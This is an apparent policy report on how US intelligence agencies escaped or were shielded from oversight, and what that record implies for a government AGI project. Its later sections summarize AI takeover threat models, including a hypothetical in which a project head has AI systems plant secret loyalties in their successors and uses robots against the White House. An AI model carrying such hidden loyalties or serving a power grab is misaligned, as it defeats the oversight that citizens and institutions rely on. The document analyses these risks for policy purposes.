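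The administration also tried to prevent other companies from setting similar limits. In May officials were circulating draft language that would let agencies use the technology they buy without outside conditions, according to Government Executive's *White House weighs reining in contractors' control over how agencies use AI* (2026). The June memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, which they report to two White House advisers. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, summarized by Fudan University, links the rule on disabling systems to the dispute with Anthropic.

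The government reasonably argues that voters choose the president, not the managers of an AI company, and that commanders need to know a supplier will not switch off a system during a war. The memorandum presents its rules as protecting the constitutional chain of command.

Nevertheless, Anthropic's contractual limit would have ruled out mass domestic surveillance whatever the executive branch's lawyers concluded about its legality. The memorandum forbids only surveillance that is unauthorized or unlawful, and those lawyers usually decide what that means. After 2001 they secretly decided that warrantless wiretapping was lawful, and in 2006 they persuaded a secret court that the NSA could collect almost everyone's telephone records.

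The contract would still have been a fragile protection. The government can buy from a competitor that asks for fewer conditions. If an agency runs a model on its own classified computers, the company may not be able to see how the agency uses it. Only the company could enforce the contract, so the people under surveillance would depend on a business that might not want to risk losing the agency as a customer.

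## Did the agencies escape oversight, or did the overseers let them?

It is too early to judge how well anyone oversees the NSA's work on AI, but the seven older cases can be compared. Six of the cases involved a total of nine secret programs, and the seventh, Section 702, rested on a public law. A president or cabinet officer knew about at least part of each secret program. For six of the nine programs, someone in Congress also knew something while the program was running.

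| Program | Who ordered it | Who knew in the rest of the executive branch | Who knew in Congress | Which judges knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | The Army, with Truman's later backing | Truman and some defense secretaries | Two committee chairmen, in 1948 | None |
| Mail opening in New York | CIA officials | Some postmasters general and an attorney general, in part | Nobody known until 1973 | None |
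| COINTELPRO | J. Edgar Hoover | Eisenhower and some attorneys general, in part | A House subcommittee, in part | None |
| CHAOS | Richard Helms, pressed by Johnson | Johnson's and Nixon's aides | Four members, from 1973 | None |
| MINARET | The FBI, the Army and others, by request | Two attorneys general and two defense secretaries, in outline | Nobody known | None |
| Iran-Contra | Reagan, through his staff | Reagan and senior officials, in part | Nobody known; officials lied to members who asked | None |
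| STELLARWIND | George W. Bush | A few people the White House chose | Four members at first | The FISA court's presiding judge |
| Telephone records | Bush, then the FISA court | The Bush and Obama administrations | Four committees; others in outline | The FISA court |
| CIA interrogation | Bush (detention) and the CIA (methods) | The White House and Justice Department | Committee leaders, from September 2002 | None |
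| Section 702 | Congress | The law was public | The law was public | The FISA court |

### How long the programs stayed secret

Officials often denied the first press reports, so the times below run until the government confirmed a program or could no longer plausibly deny it.

| Program | Start to exposure | Years | How it came out | What ended it | Who was punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | Aug. 1945 to Nov. 1975 | 30.2 | Senate investigation | Defense secretary, as investigators closed in | Nobody |
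| Mail opening in New York | 1952 to 1975 | About 23 | Press and official inquiries | CIA director, fearing scandal | Nobody prosecuted |
| COINTELPRO | Aug. 1956 to March 1971 | 14.6 | Burglary of an FBI office | FBI, after the burglary | Nobody prosecuted |
| MINARET | Oct. 1967 to Oct. 1975 | 8.0 | Senate hearing | Attorney general, after a court ruling | Nobody |
| CHAOS | Aug. 1967 to Dec. 1974 | 7.3 | New York Times | CIA, months before the article | One official forced to retire |
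| Telephone records | May 2006 to June 2013 | 7.0 | Edward Snowden's leak | A 2015 law | Nobody but Snowden charged |
| CIA interrogation | March 2002 to Sept. 2006 | 4.5 | Bush's announcement | Executive order in 2009, then a 2015 law | Nobody who designed or ran it |
| STELLARWIND | Oct. 2001 to Dec. 2005 | 4.2 | New York Times | Court orders replaced Bush's by 2007 | Nobody |
| Iran-Contra | June 1984 to Nov. 1986 | 2.4 | A downed plane and a Lebanese magazine | Exposure | 11 convicted; later reversals and pardons |
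| Section 702 | Public from 2008 | None | Court opinions revealed the FBI's misuse | Lapsed in 2026, but collection continues | Nobody known |

The median for the nine secret programs is 7.3 years. Taking one program from each of the six secret cases gives a median of just under six years. The nine-program median would rise to eight years if the NSA's collection of telephone records were counted from 2001, when it began on Bush's orders.

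All these figures are probably too low, because they leave out programs that nobody has exposed. If three similar programs had stayed secret for good, the median for all 12 would be more than 11 years. The nine times are also not independent. Four of the programs came out between December 1974 and November 1975, as one newspaper article led to several investigations. Without that article, some of them might have stayed secret much longer.

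The programs that began after 1975 became public within seven years, while the earlier ones took at least seven. Secrets may have become harder to keep, but the comparison also leaves out programs that are still secret. A program that began in 2010 and stays hidden for 30 years won't be counted until 2040, so recent programs will always seem to come out quickly.

### The rogue elephant

Senator Frank Church called the CIA a "rogue elephant" on July 18, 1975, but later repudiated the phrase (Today in Civil Liberties History, *Senator Church Calls CIA "Rogue Elephant"*). Otis Pike, a New York Democrat who led a parallel investigation in the House, privately began with the same suspicion. *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* (Haines 1998) recounts that Pike came to think better of the agency, saying, "The CIA never did anything the White House didn't want."

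The House Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992) calls the CIA "utterly responsive" to the president and the national security adviser. The committee's staff read ten years of approvals by the Forty Committee, the senior officials who were supposed to review major covert actions. The CIA submitted 88 percent of the proposals, but that figure overstates how much the agency set its own agenda, because the White House often told it to draw up a plan. People outside the agency proposed most of the secret wars and arms shipments, some of them over the CIA's objections.

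The same records show how little anyone examined the orders. The Forty Committee held one formal meeting in 1972 and none in the next two years. Its members usually approved projects by telephone, sometimes knowing only basic details. At other times, they learned that the president had already started an operation. The CIA's director decided which of the agency's projects were sensitive enough to send to the committee. According to Time's *Nobody Asked*, the Church Committee found that the CIA had conducted about 900 major covert operations between 1961 and 1975, many of them without proper supervision by the White House or Congress.

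The House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the Pike Committee's report until the president certified that it was safe to release, and the public read it only because someone leaked it to the Village Voice.

Pike's conclusion fits CHAOS, which grew because two presidents kept rejecting the CIA's answer, and the later programs that Reagan and Bush started. It does not fit all the domestic programs. According to the Church Committee, the CIA and NSA concealed their mail opening and message interception from President Nixon. The FBI had a "Do Not File" procedure that let its managers keep control of sensitive operations while leaving little for outsiders to find. The Church Committee also held a public hearing on toxic agents that the CIA had stored without authorization.

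It is also hard to tell from documents whether an agency obeyed a president or deceived him, because officials planned covert operations so that presidents could deny knowing about them. The Church Committee's *The President's Office* reports that Helms described the Forty Committee's predecessor as a "circuit-breaker" that protected the president when operations failed. Bromley Smith, who worked for the National Security Council from 1958 to 1969, said the government could do certain things without telling the president. Henry Kissinger, by contrast, testified that presidents had personally approved every covert operation in his time and almost certainly before it. If the files contain no presidential order, either the agency acted alone or the president's aides kept his approval out of the files.

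### Overseers who preferred not to know

The Church Committee blamed both the agencies and their overseers. Agencies had hidden improper work from officials they had a duty to inform. But presidents, attorneys general and Congress had made this easier by giving vague orders, setting few rules and showing "a reluctance to know about secret details of programs."

The CIA was opening mail, and when it offered to tell Postmaster General J. Edward Day the secret, he replied, "I would rather not know anything about it." Robert Kennedy asked the FBI to evaluate its wiretaps on Martin Luther King after 60 days, and apparently never complained when no evaluation came. His brother's assassination a month after the wiretaps began may partly explain his silence. In 1964 Nicholas Katzenbach and a colleague warned President Johnson that the FBI was offering reporters tapes of King. Johnson promised to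 contact Hoover, but Katzenbach and his colleague never learned whether he did.

Some members of Congress protected the FBI. According to an FBI memo, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee investigating electronic surveillance promised in 1966 not to embarrass the FBI and agreed not to call its witnesses. John Rooney, who chaired the House subcommittee that approved the FBI's budget, told a television interviewer in 1971 that the FBI had given him information from wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr. Asked whether that was proper, Rooney said, "Why not?" Hoover appears to have told Rooney's subcommittee more about COINTELPRO than he told the Justice Department or the White House.

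Other overseers disapproved but did nothing. J. William Fulbright chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. When he learned that the CIA was undermining Chile's elected government, he said he was against interfering in other countries' elections but called it "a long-continued practice," according to *Church Committee Created*. Frank Church complained that "the watchdog committee never really watched the dog," according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021).

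### Waiting for the alarm

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that legislators who rarely inspect an agency or hold hearings on it may still be controlling it. They contrasted routine inspections, which they called "police patrol" oversight, with "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to challenge an agency and steps in when someone complains. The second approach saves members time and lets them concentrate on problems that voters care about.

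Congress can rely on people to complain about an agency only if they know when it has harmed them. A farmer who loses a subsidy will notice, but someone whose telegram the NSA has copied probably won't. COINTELPRO's targets could see the anonymous letters but did not know that the FBI had written them. Secrecy therefore keeps most complaints from reaching Congress.

Secrecy can also make accurate warnings easy to ignore. In 1985 the New York Times reported that Oliver North was helping the Contras, and the House intelligence committee accepted the White House's denial. In 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA was collecting call records, and a judge dismissed the customers' lawsuit because the evidence was a state secret. If someone outside the executive branch had been able to check these reports, they might have confirmed North's operation about 15 months earlier and the telephone program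 seven years earlier.

Loch Johnson, a political scientist who had been Church's assistant on the committee, objects in *Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies* (2004) to a related theory, that Congress controls agencies in advance through the laws that create them. He found that weak review by Congress had allowed a dangerous loss of civil liberties. The laws did little to restrain the agencies at first. The law that created the CIA was loosely worded, and Truman had created the NSA without any such law.

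Johnson argues more broadly that Congress acts mainly after a scandal. *Rediscovering Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (Langston, 2015) summarizes how Johnson divides this history: trust until 1974, skepticism during the Church Committee's investigation, an uneasy partnership from 1976 to 1986, and distrust after Iran-Contra. The dates of the major reforms mostly support Johnson. Congress created its intelligence committees and passed FISA after the investigations of 1975, gave the CIA an independent inspector general after Iran-Contra, and banned bulk collection of telephone records after Snowden's disclosures.

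The best counterexample is the first Boland Amendment, which Congress passed in 1982 because members suspected where Reagan's policy in Nicaragua was heading. They could act early because they already knew about the war and the CIA needed them to fund it.

### Expertise, votes and permanent officials

In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart attributes Congress's weak oversight of intelligence to its members' incentives. She argues that few legislators arrive with any knowledge of intelligence, and that they gain little by acquiring it. No large group of voters will reward a member for careful work on intelligence, and most of that work is secret. Congress also weakens its committees by dividing control of the intelligence budget among several of them.

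The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks had reached a similar view. According to the Congressional Research Service, it called congressional oversight "dysfunctional" and proposed either a joint intelligence committee or committees that could both authorize and fund intelligence activities. Congress did not combine the two intelligence committees, but in October 2004 the Senate abolished its committee's eight-year term limit so that members could build up experience, and funded a designated staff aide for each member.

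At the time, the White House was hiding STELLARWIND from nearly all of those members, so experience and staff could not have helped them oversee it. Jay Rockefeller fits Zegart's account better, because he knew about the program but felt unable to evaluate it without expert help. Ron Wyden is harder for that account to explain. He understood the telephone program well and objected to it for years, but he could not tell voters or most of his colleagues what he was objecting to.

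In *National Security and Double Government* (2014), the law professor Michael Glennon argues that several hundred senior managers in the security agencies make most national security policy, while presidents, legislators and judges only appear to control it. In Glennon's account, elected officials defer to the managers because the managers know more and because nobody wants to be blamed for an attack. This would explain why Obama kept so many of Bush's programs.

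Katzenbach told the Church Committee about something similar at the FBI, where Hoover considered an activity authorized if any attorney general had ever approved it or received a memo from which he might have guessed at it. COINTELPRO's operations against Communists continued through the Kennedy, Johnson and early Nixon administrations based on what Hoover had told Eisenhower. The telephone program also continued after the president who began it left office.

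Glennon's theory is weaker on how programs begin. Johnson pushed the CIA into studying protesters, Reagan's aides bypassed the departments to run the Contra operation, and Bush ordered STELLARWIND after Vice President Cheney asked what more the NSA could do. In these cases, elected leaders wanted more than the permanent officials had been doing.

### Closely watched presidents and careful lawyers

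Jack Goldsmith, who had challenged STELLARWIND's legal basis in 2004, argues in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that courts, Congress, government lawyers, inspectors general, journalists and human rights groups watched the presidents after 2001 more closely than any wartime president before them. By the end of Bush's second term, this scrutiny had pushed many of his policies onto a firmer legal footing, which is one reason Obama could keep them.

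Much of Goldsmith's account is true. The New York Times exposed STELLARWIND while it was still running, Goldsmith and his colleagues made Bush change it, and five inspectors general later investigated it. But when Goldsmith published the book, a year before Snowden's leak, the FISA court had been approving the telephone program for six years, and most members of Congress had never received a proper explanation of it. The checks he describes did more to improve the legal authority for surveillance than to limit the amount of it.

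In *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015), Margo Schlanger, a law professor and former civil rights official at the Department of Homeland Security, argues that the NSA had come to take legal rules seriously and employed many people to enforce them. But lawyers and compliance staff mostly ask whether the agency may do something, and hardly anyone has the job of asking whether it should. If the rules allow too much, an agency can follow them carefully and still badly harm people's privacy.

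Section 702 supports Schlanger's view. The NSA almost always follows its rules for choosing foreign targets, but that does not settle whether the FBI should be able to search the collected data for information about Americans without a warrant. Rules still matter, though, since the FBI made far fewer of these searches after officials tightened the requirements for them.

### What stopped the programs

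The Church Committee concluded that publicity was the most effective way to end or reform abusive domestic operations. Its examples extended beyond the FBI and CIA to the Army, which first tried to limit its files on civilian protesters in 1970, after a magazine article about the files. The Defense Department imposed controls in March 1971, after NBC News reported that the Army had been watching a senator and a congressman. Lawyers inside and outside the Army had advised that the Army's monitoring of domestic radio messages was illegal, but the Army did not move to stop it until the press found out.

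Exposure directly ended two of the nine secret programs, COINTELPRO and the Iran-Contra operation, and led Congress to end a third, the bulk collection of telephone records. Four others stopped before the public learned of them, but fear of exposure influenced the decisions to end at least three of those four (SHAMROCK, MINARET and mail opening).

Lawyers could stop a program when they had the authority to refuse and the agency believed they would use it. Elliot Richardson's letter about the watch lists stopped one program, and the threatened resignations of 2004 stopped another for a few months. But when the CIA's general counsel objected to helping the NSA, the NSA carried on without the CIA.

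Judges seldom ended a program themselves. The Supreme Court's *Keith* ruling worked by making the NSA fear trials. In 2015 an appeals court found the telephone program illegal but let it continue because Congress was about to vote. Congress voted because Section 215 was expiring, which meant supporters couldn't keep the program by doing nothing. A similar deadline accomplished less in 2026, because existing court orders stayed in force after Section 702 lapsed.

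Investigations mostly came too late to stop the programs they studied, but they led to laws, including FISA and the 2015 limits on interrogation, that made some of the same methods harder to use again. Prosecution did little to restrain the agencies. Under an agreement that lasted from the 1950s until January 1975, the Justice Department let the CIA withhold the names of employees who had almost certainly committed crimes if prosecuting them would reveal secrets.

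### Escape, acquiescence or a president's orders

Mail opening is the clearest case of an agency escaping oversight. CIA officials got permission to photograph envelopes, but then started opening letters and misled Nixon about it, though Day could have learned the truth if he had listened. COINTELPRO's operations against Black groups and the New Left also escaped oversight, because Hoover never told his superiors about them. SHAMROCK escaped gradually. Truman's officials and two congressional chairmen went along with copying foreign governments' telegrams, but later overseers did not know that the NSA could search everyone's telegrams by computer.

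Cabinet officers went along with MINARET, and several officials went along with COINTELPRO's operations against Communists and the Klan. The FISA court and four congressional committees went along with the collection of telephone records, though the judges did not fully understand what they were approving because of the NSA's false reports. Congress openly accepted the risk of misuse each time it renewed Section 702.

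CHAOS, Iran-Contra, STELLARWIND and the CIA's prisons began with pressure or orders from a president. The people carrying out those orders then often misled Congress or told only a few members what they were doing. An agency can therefore obey the president while escaping oversight by Congress. All four secret programs that began after 1980 started with some form of presidential approval, including the NSA's collection of telephone records, which Bush ordered in 2001. Four programs are a small sample, but they suggest that the reforms of the 1970s made it harder for an agency to act alone than for a president to use one in secret.

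When an agency evades its overseers, investigators need to search its files themselves, and officials need to expect punishment for lying. Neither the Church Committee nor Dianne Feinstein's staff could freely search the CIA's records. When overseers acquiesce, it helps more to inform more legislators, publish the government's interpretation of the law and force regular votes. When the president gives the order, executive orders and inspectors general are weak protection, because a president can rewrite the orders and dismiss the inspectors. Statutes, independent judges and control of the budget are harder for a president to remove, but they also depend on officials who will refuse an illegal order. In 1984 the CIA obeyed Congress and stopped arming the Contras, but Reagan's staff found other people to do it.

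## How far the record applies to an AGI project

People have been proposing a government AGI project since at least 2024. That June, *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

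The agencies' history suggests a warning about any such project with an intelligence agency inside it or close to it. As an argument, the warning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence agencies, and presidents acting through them, have repeatedly used powerful secret tools in ways the law did not allow.
2. The checks that ended or limited those programs needed time, insiders willing to refuse or leak, and outsiders whose help the agencies could not do without.
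3. An AGI project would leave less time, employ fewer people who might object and need less from outsiders.
4. The same checks would therefore probably fail.

### What the old cases can support

The old cases show that agencies have broken the law in secret, often with a president's backing. We can't tell from them what share of secret programs broke the law, because nobody can count the ones that stayed within it. The share may be low. Under Section 702, for example, the NSA almost always follows its rules for choosing targets. But a low rate of abuse would be less reassuring if a single misuse of AGI could do lasting harm.

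Insiders acted as a check on the agencies in several cases. The officials who threatened to resign in 2004 and Edward Snowden in 2013 could act only because they had access to secret information. Outside companies were a much weaker check. The telegraph companies handed over messages for decades against their lawyers' advice, and telephone companies helped the NSA after 2001.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons is the best recent test of a company's refusal. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told his department to bar its contractors from working with the company. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*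 (2026) recounts that officials had also reportedly threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. An article in Lawfare argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI so that they don't depend on whichever executive or defense secretary is in office.

In CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), the NSA's first chief risk officer recalls the "painful chasm" that opened after Snowden's leaks. Technology companies became warier of the agencies after 2013, but only once the public knew what the companies had been helping them do. An AGI project that needed companies less would therefore lose a check that had seldom worked in secret, which would matter less than losing the checks that time and insiders provide.

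### Months instead of years

The nine secret programs took between 2.4 and 30 years to become public, and AI can change a great deal in less time. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people could solve completely, and frontier models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, in November, the foundation verified a score of 100 percent by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Even the Iran-Contra operation, the quickest of the nine to become public, stayed secret more than three times as long as those eight months.

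In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how progress could speed up further if AI systems help build better AI systems, which would then be better at building the next ones. The result could be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They think the early stages may have begun, because coding agents already do crucial work in AI engineering. They also report the skeptics' answer that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production before they change much. A model's test scores are therefore a poor measure of what an agency could do with it.

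Exposing a program also does not by itself stop it. After Snowden's leak, the NSA kept collecting telephone records in bulk for almost two and a half years. An AGI project could develop several generations of models while Congress was still debating the first.

On the other hand, an AGI project would be hard to hide. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a project on the necessary scale could probably not be kept secret from rival countries. In 2026 reporters found out within months that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause codebreaking research. But that request went to private companies with many employees, and it would have been easier to keep secret inside an agency. Congress could also know that a project exists without understanding what it does. In 2010 every member knew about the NSA, but few understood what it was doing with telephone records.

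The shortage of time is therefore a serious problem, though how serious depends on how quickly an agency could turn a better model into real power.

### When AI replaces the staff

Large secret programs have needed large staffs. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue that advanced AI could end this dependence on people. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. AI systems could do those jobs while obeying one person.

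"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, developers could build in a secret loyalty, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for their own use. Any one of these would make the others easier. In the paper's hypothetical example, the head of a government AGI project gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He tells these systems to build a hidden loyalty into their successors. No outside organization has good enough tools to detect it, and the armed forces install the successors in drones and tanks. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, the head of the project orders robots to surround the White House.

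This scenario requires AI far more capable than today's, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The first two dangers also depend on the government using AI widely in its most important institutions, which would take time and be partly visible. Exclusive access is a more immediate problem, because developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and a government project would have security reasons to keep its best models to itself.

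The history suggests human staff were not a very good check either. The CIA briefed more than 600 employees on CHAOS, and the operation continued despite objections from middle managers. Burglars exposed COINTELPRO after the FBI's agents had kept it secret for 14 years. An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better check than most of these people were.

However, someone would have to tell the system what was illegal. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military system that its developers train to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Such a system would have faced a conflict in November 2001, when a statute required court orders for wiretaps but the Justice Department issued an opinion that the president could ignore it. The NSA's general counsel accepted the opinion after hearing a paragraph or two. A person in that position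 can later change their mind, resign or call a reporter, but a model can do so only if its developers have left it free to.

### The double black box

AI could also make it harder for the remaining staff to do their jobs. The law professor Ashley Deeks points out that outsiders cannot see how national security agencies make decisions, and that often nobody can see how an AI system reached its answer. She calls this combination a "double black box," which is also the title of her 2025 book, excerpted in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*.

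Agency lawyers are one of the main checks on secret work, because few cases reach a court. According to Deeks, they would struggle to find out what data a contractor had used to train a model, and therefore whether the government had collected some of it without a required warrant. They could question an official about the reasons for a decision, but might not be able to find out which factors had produced a model's output. Some laws assume that a human will make a particular judgment, and lawyers would have to decide whether a machine could make it instead. Engineers who may know little law would gain much of the power to shape operations, because they would choose what a system should prioritize.

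Assigning blame would become harder too. People outside the government often cannot tell which agency carried out an operation. With AI, they would also have to work out whether an error came from the developer, the data or the official who relied on the answer.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center agrees with much of this, and adds in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025) that the rules for reporting covert action to Congress assume separate, identifiable operations. An AI system might run all day in the background, and members of Congress would have to decide which of its thousands of outputs they needed to hear about. Patel also doubts that AI companies would restrain the agencies, since the companies have promoted military AI and warned against regulation.

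The old cases are mostly about secrecy, which is a different problem from opacity, where even people with access to a system don't fully understand it. Recognizing that the CIA was opening letters, for example, took no technical expertise. The closest precedent for opacity is the NSA's "alert list." Nobody at the agency understood the whole system behind it, but Justice Department lawyers still discovered the violations. Patel notes that the government has since released FISA court opinions, usually redacted, about programs it had long hidden, and takes this as a sign that the government could reveal more about its AI systems too.

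*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports that Deeks has suggested several ways for Congress to respond, but that in a March 2026 lecture she expected only small steps unless a major crisis forced larger ones. That would match the pattern of reform after scandals since 1975, which would be worrying for a technology that might not allow a second chance.

### A project with its own income

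Congress has had more control over secret programs through their funding than through most of its other powers. An AGI project would at first need a great deal of money. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and thinks it would therefore have to be involved. The need for this funding would give members far more leverage than they had over SHAMROCK, which cost the government little because telegraph companies supplied the telegrams.

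Congress could lose this leverage once the project had something to sell. Davidson and colleagues think AI systems that outperform human experts could bring in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment. In the 1980s the Enterprise's income helped keep a war going against Congress's wishes. An AGI project with its own customers could pay for work that Congress had refused to fund, without relying on missile sales or money from the Saudi king.

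The law normally requires officials to send money the government receives to the Treasury. That rule would restrain a project inside an agency, but it might not cover the income of a company the government hired or partly owned. By April 2026 the US government had become the largest shareholder of the chipmaker Intel and the mining company MP Materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). Joint ownership of an AGI project would therefore no longer be very unusual.

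The Commission's plan would loosen Congress's control even before the project earned anything. The Commission asks Congress for "broad multiyear contracting authority" to pay AI, cloud and data center companies. Builders of large computing centers need long contracts, but Congress would have less money to withhold in each year those contracts already covered.

Congress could forbid the project from earning money, or from spending it on advertising, media companies or lobbying. Hadshar and colleagues suggest such limits in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), but warn that the government could easily reverse them.

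### The case for government control

The best argument for a government project is the danger of a private one. Aschenbrenner argues that if a private company built superintelligence, its chief executive would command the most powerful weapon in the world. The executive might be able to overthrow the government without any help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them.

Democracies have long insisted that governments, not businesses, control the armed forces. The US military already has the physical power to take over the country, but laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented that for more than two centuries. AI companies' governance, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested," Aschenbrenner writes. The remark fits OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

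Security is the other main reason. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could stop determined Chinese spies from stealing a model. He expects the intelligence agencies to vet researchers, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what such a project would have to protect, including data centers, chip supplies and its own staff.

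Aschenbrenner does not insist on nationalizing the laboratories. He says they could instead form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He notes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the original Manhattan Project. To avoid repeating this secrecy, he suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials.

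This is a strong case against leaving superintelligence to an unelected executive, but a weaker one for trusting a secret government project. The chain of command has worked partly because officers could refuse illegal orders, and that check could disappear if AI takes over human work, as Aschenbrenner expects. Constant monitoring would catch spies, but it would also discourage employees from reporting abuses. The record Aschenbrenner praises is mostly the military's record of staying out of politics, which is much better than the intelligence agencies' record of obeying surveillance law.

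Others support public control for different reasons. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that both companies' founders promised to serve humanity but ended up protecting investors. Altman said in 2026 that it had long seemed "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*). A publicly owned project need not be secret. If it were civilian, it could publish its rules and answer to ordinary congressional committees, and much of the warning from the intelligence agencies' past would then not apply.

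The Commission was more concerned with China. All 12 members approved its report, which describes Chinese leaders as seeking dominance in several advanced technologies, including AI. Besides the long contracts, the Commission wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating," which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. Speed would be a reasonable priority if the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. But the recommendation doesn't specify which agency would run the program or who would oversee it.

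### The case against a single project

Hadshar and colleagues think merging the West's AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to notice each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their models, which spreads advanced AI more widely. A single project would have no such rivals and would work more closely with the president than any of several companies could.

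Designers could give a single project formal checks and let other companies adapt and sell its models. But these rules would only be policy, without the competitive pressure that forces companies to behave in certain ways to survive. Hadshar and colleagues ask what would stop the project from ignoring its rules once it was powerful enough.

They acknowledge their uncertainty. A single project might be much easier to protect from theft, and regulation might fail to stop several companies from racing each other at the expense of safety. They think the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

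Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind a race with China but argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let a country overpower every rival army, it would also let the few people who controlled it overpower everyone else in that country. A race would make this more likely because the project would have to work quickly, in secret and without public input, so the United States might lose its democracy in the process of winning.

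They also deny that countries are bound to race. In their model, each country scores 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. A country that races alone scores 2, and the one that holds back scores 0. (Their table reverses the last two scores, which contradicts their explanation.) Each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The difficult part is trusting the other country to hold back. In their own example, a country would still race if it saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system but a 20 percent chance that China would build one first.

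In a 2026 reply, Rendall and colleagues cite the Commission's recommendation and warn that a race could lead to defeat by China, a war or the loss of human control over AI. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American crash program could provoke it to start. In another reply, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium. If either argument is right, the government has less reason to hurry, which would give Congress and the courts more time to act.

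### Where the comparison is weak

None of the nine secret programs was an attempt to seize power. Agencies spied on Americans, harassed them, misled Congress and tortured prisoners, but presidents still left office when their terms ended. When the programs were exposed, the agencies mostly ended them or asked for legal authority. The argument that AI could enable a coup therefore depends much more on predictions about technology than on what the CIA or NSA has done.

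The history is a better guide to less dramatic abuses, which AI could greatly expand. For years, SHAMROCK and CHAOS collected more than their staffs could properly examine. An agency with millions of AI analysts could read everything it collected and write a report on every protester. It could do this while obeying a president and without planning to overthrow anyone.

An AGI project might belong to the Energy or Defense Department rather than an intelligence agency. The record would then apply mainly to the agency that controlled clearances and security. But abuses were never limited to the intelligence agencies. The Army started SHAMROCK and kept files on civilian protesters, and White House staff ran the Contra operation. These cases all involved secrecy and, usually, a senior official who wanted the work done. Moving the project to another department would not remove either condition.

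The agencies' bad record does not mean that private laboratories have a good one. Davidson and colleagues consider company executives a serious coup risk, and wrote in 2025 that no law required developers to disclose how capable their internal models were. Deeks points out that the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors. Companies have no intelligence committee or inspector general overseeing them, and no duty to obtain a presidential finding. Someone who rejects a government project because its overseers might fail still has to explain who would oversee the companies.

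AI systems could leave better evidence than people do. A model's reasoning may be obscure, but a computer can record every instruction the model receives, who sent it and what the model did next. With logs like these, Senate investigators would have relied less on memos that CIA officials had shortened or edited. But an agency might not keep such logs. The FBI did not count the searches made with its filtering tool, although a computer carried them out. An agency that controls its own logs can also delete them, just as the CIA destroyed its videotapes.

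## Which checks could bind an intelligence-run AGI project

Requiring an agency to keep logs does little if the agency can delete them. Most safeguards for an AGI project have a similar weakness, since officials have found ways around nearly every existing check. Congress could make evasion harder, but it would have to act before the people running the project could resist new rules.

### A public charter and an expiry date

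Congress could create the project through a published law that lists its permitted and forbidden uses. The law might bar officials from ranking Americans by their politics, influencing elections or training models to be loyal to a particular person. The agencies have mostly worked without such limits, because Congress never passed the charters the Church Committee wanted.

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has written a short ban of this kind, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. It would bar the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis," wherever the data came from. The department could never use AI solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. The defense secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons but not those on surveillance.

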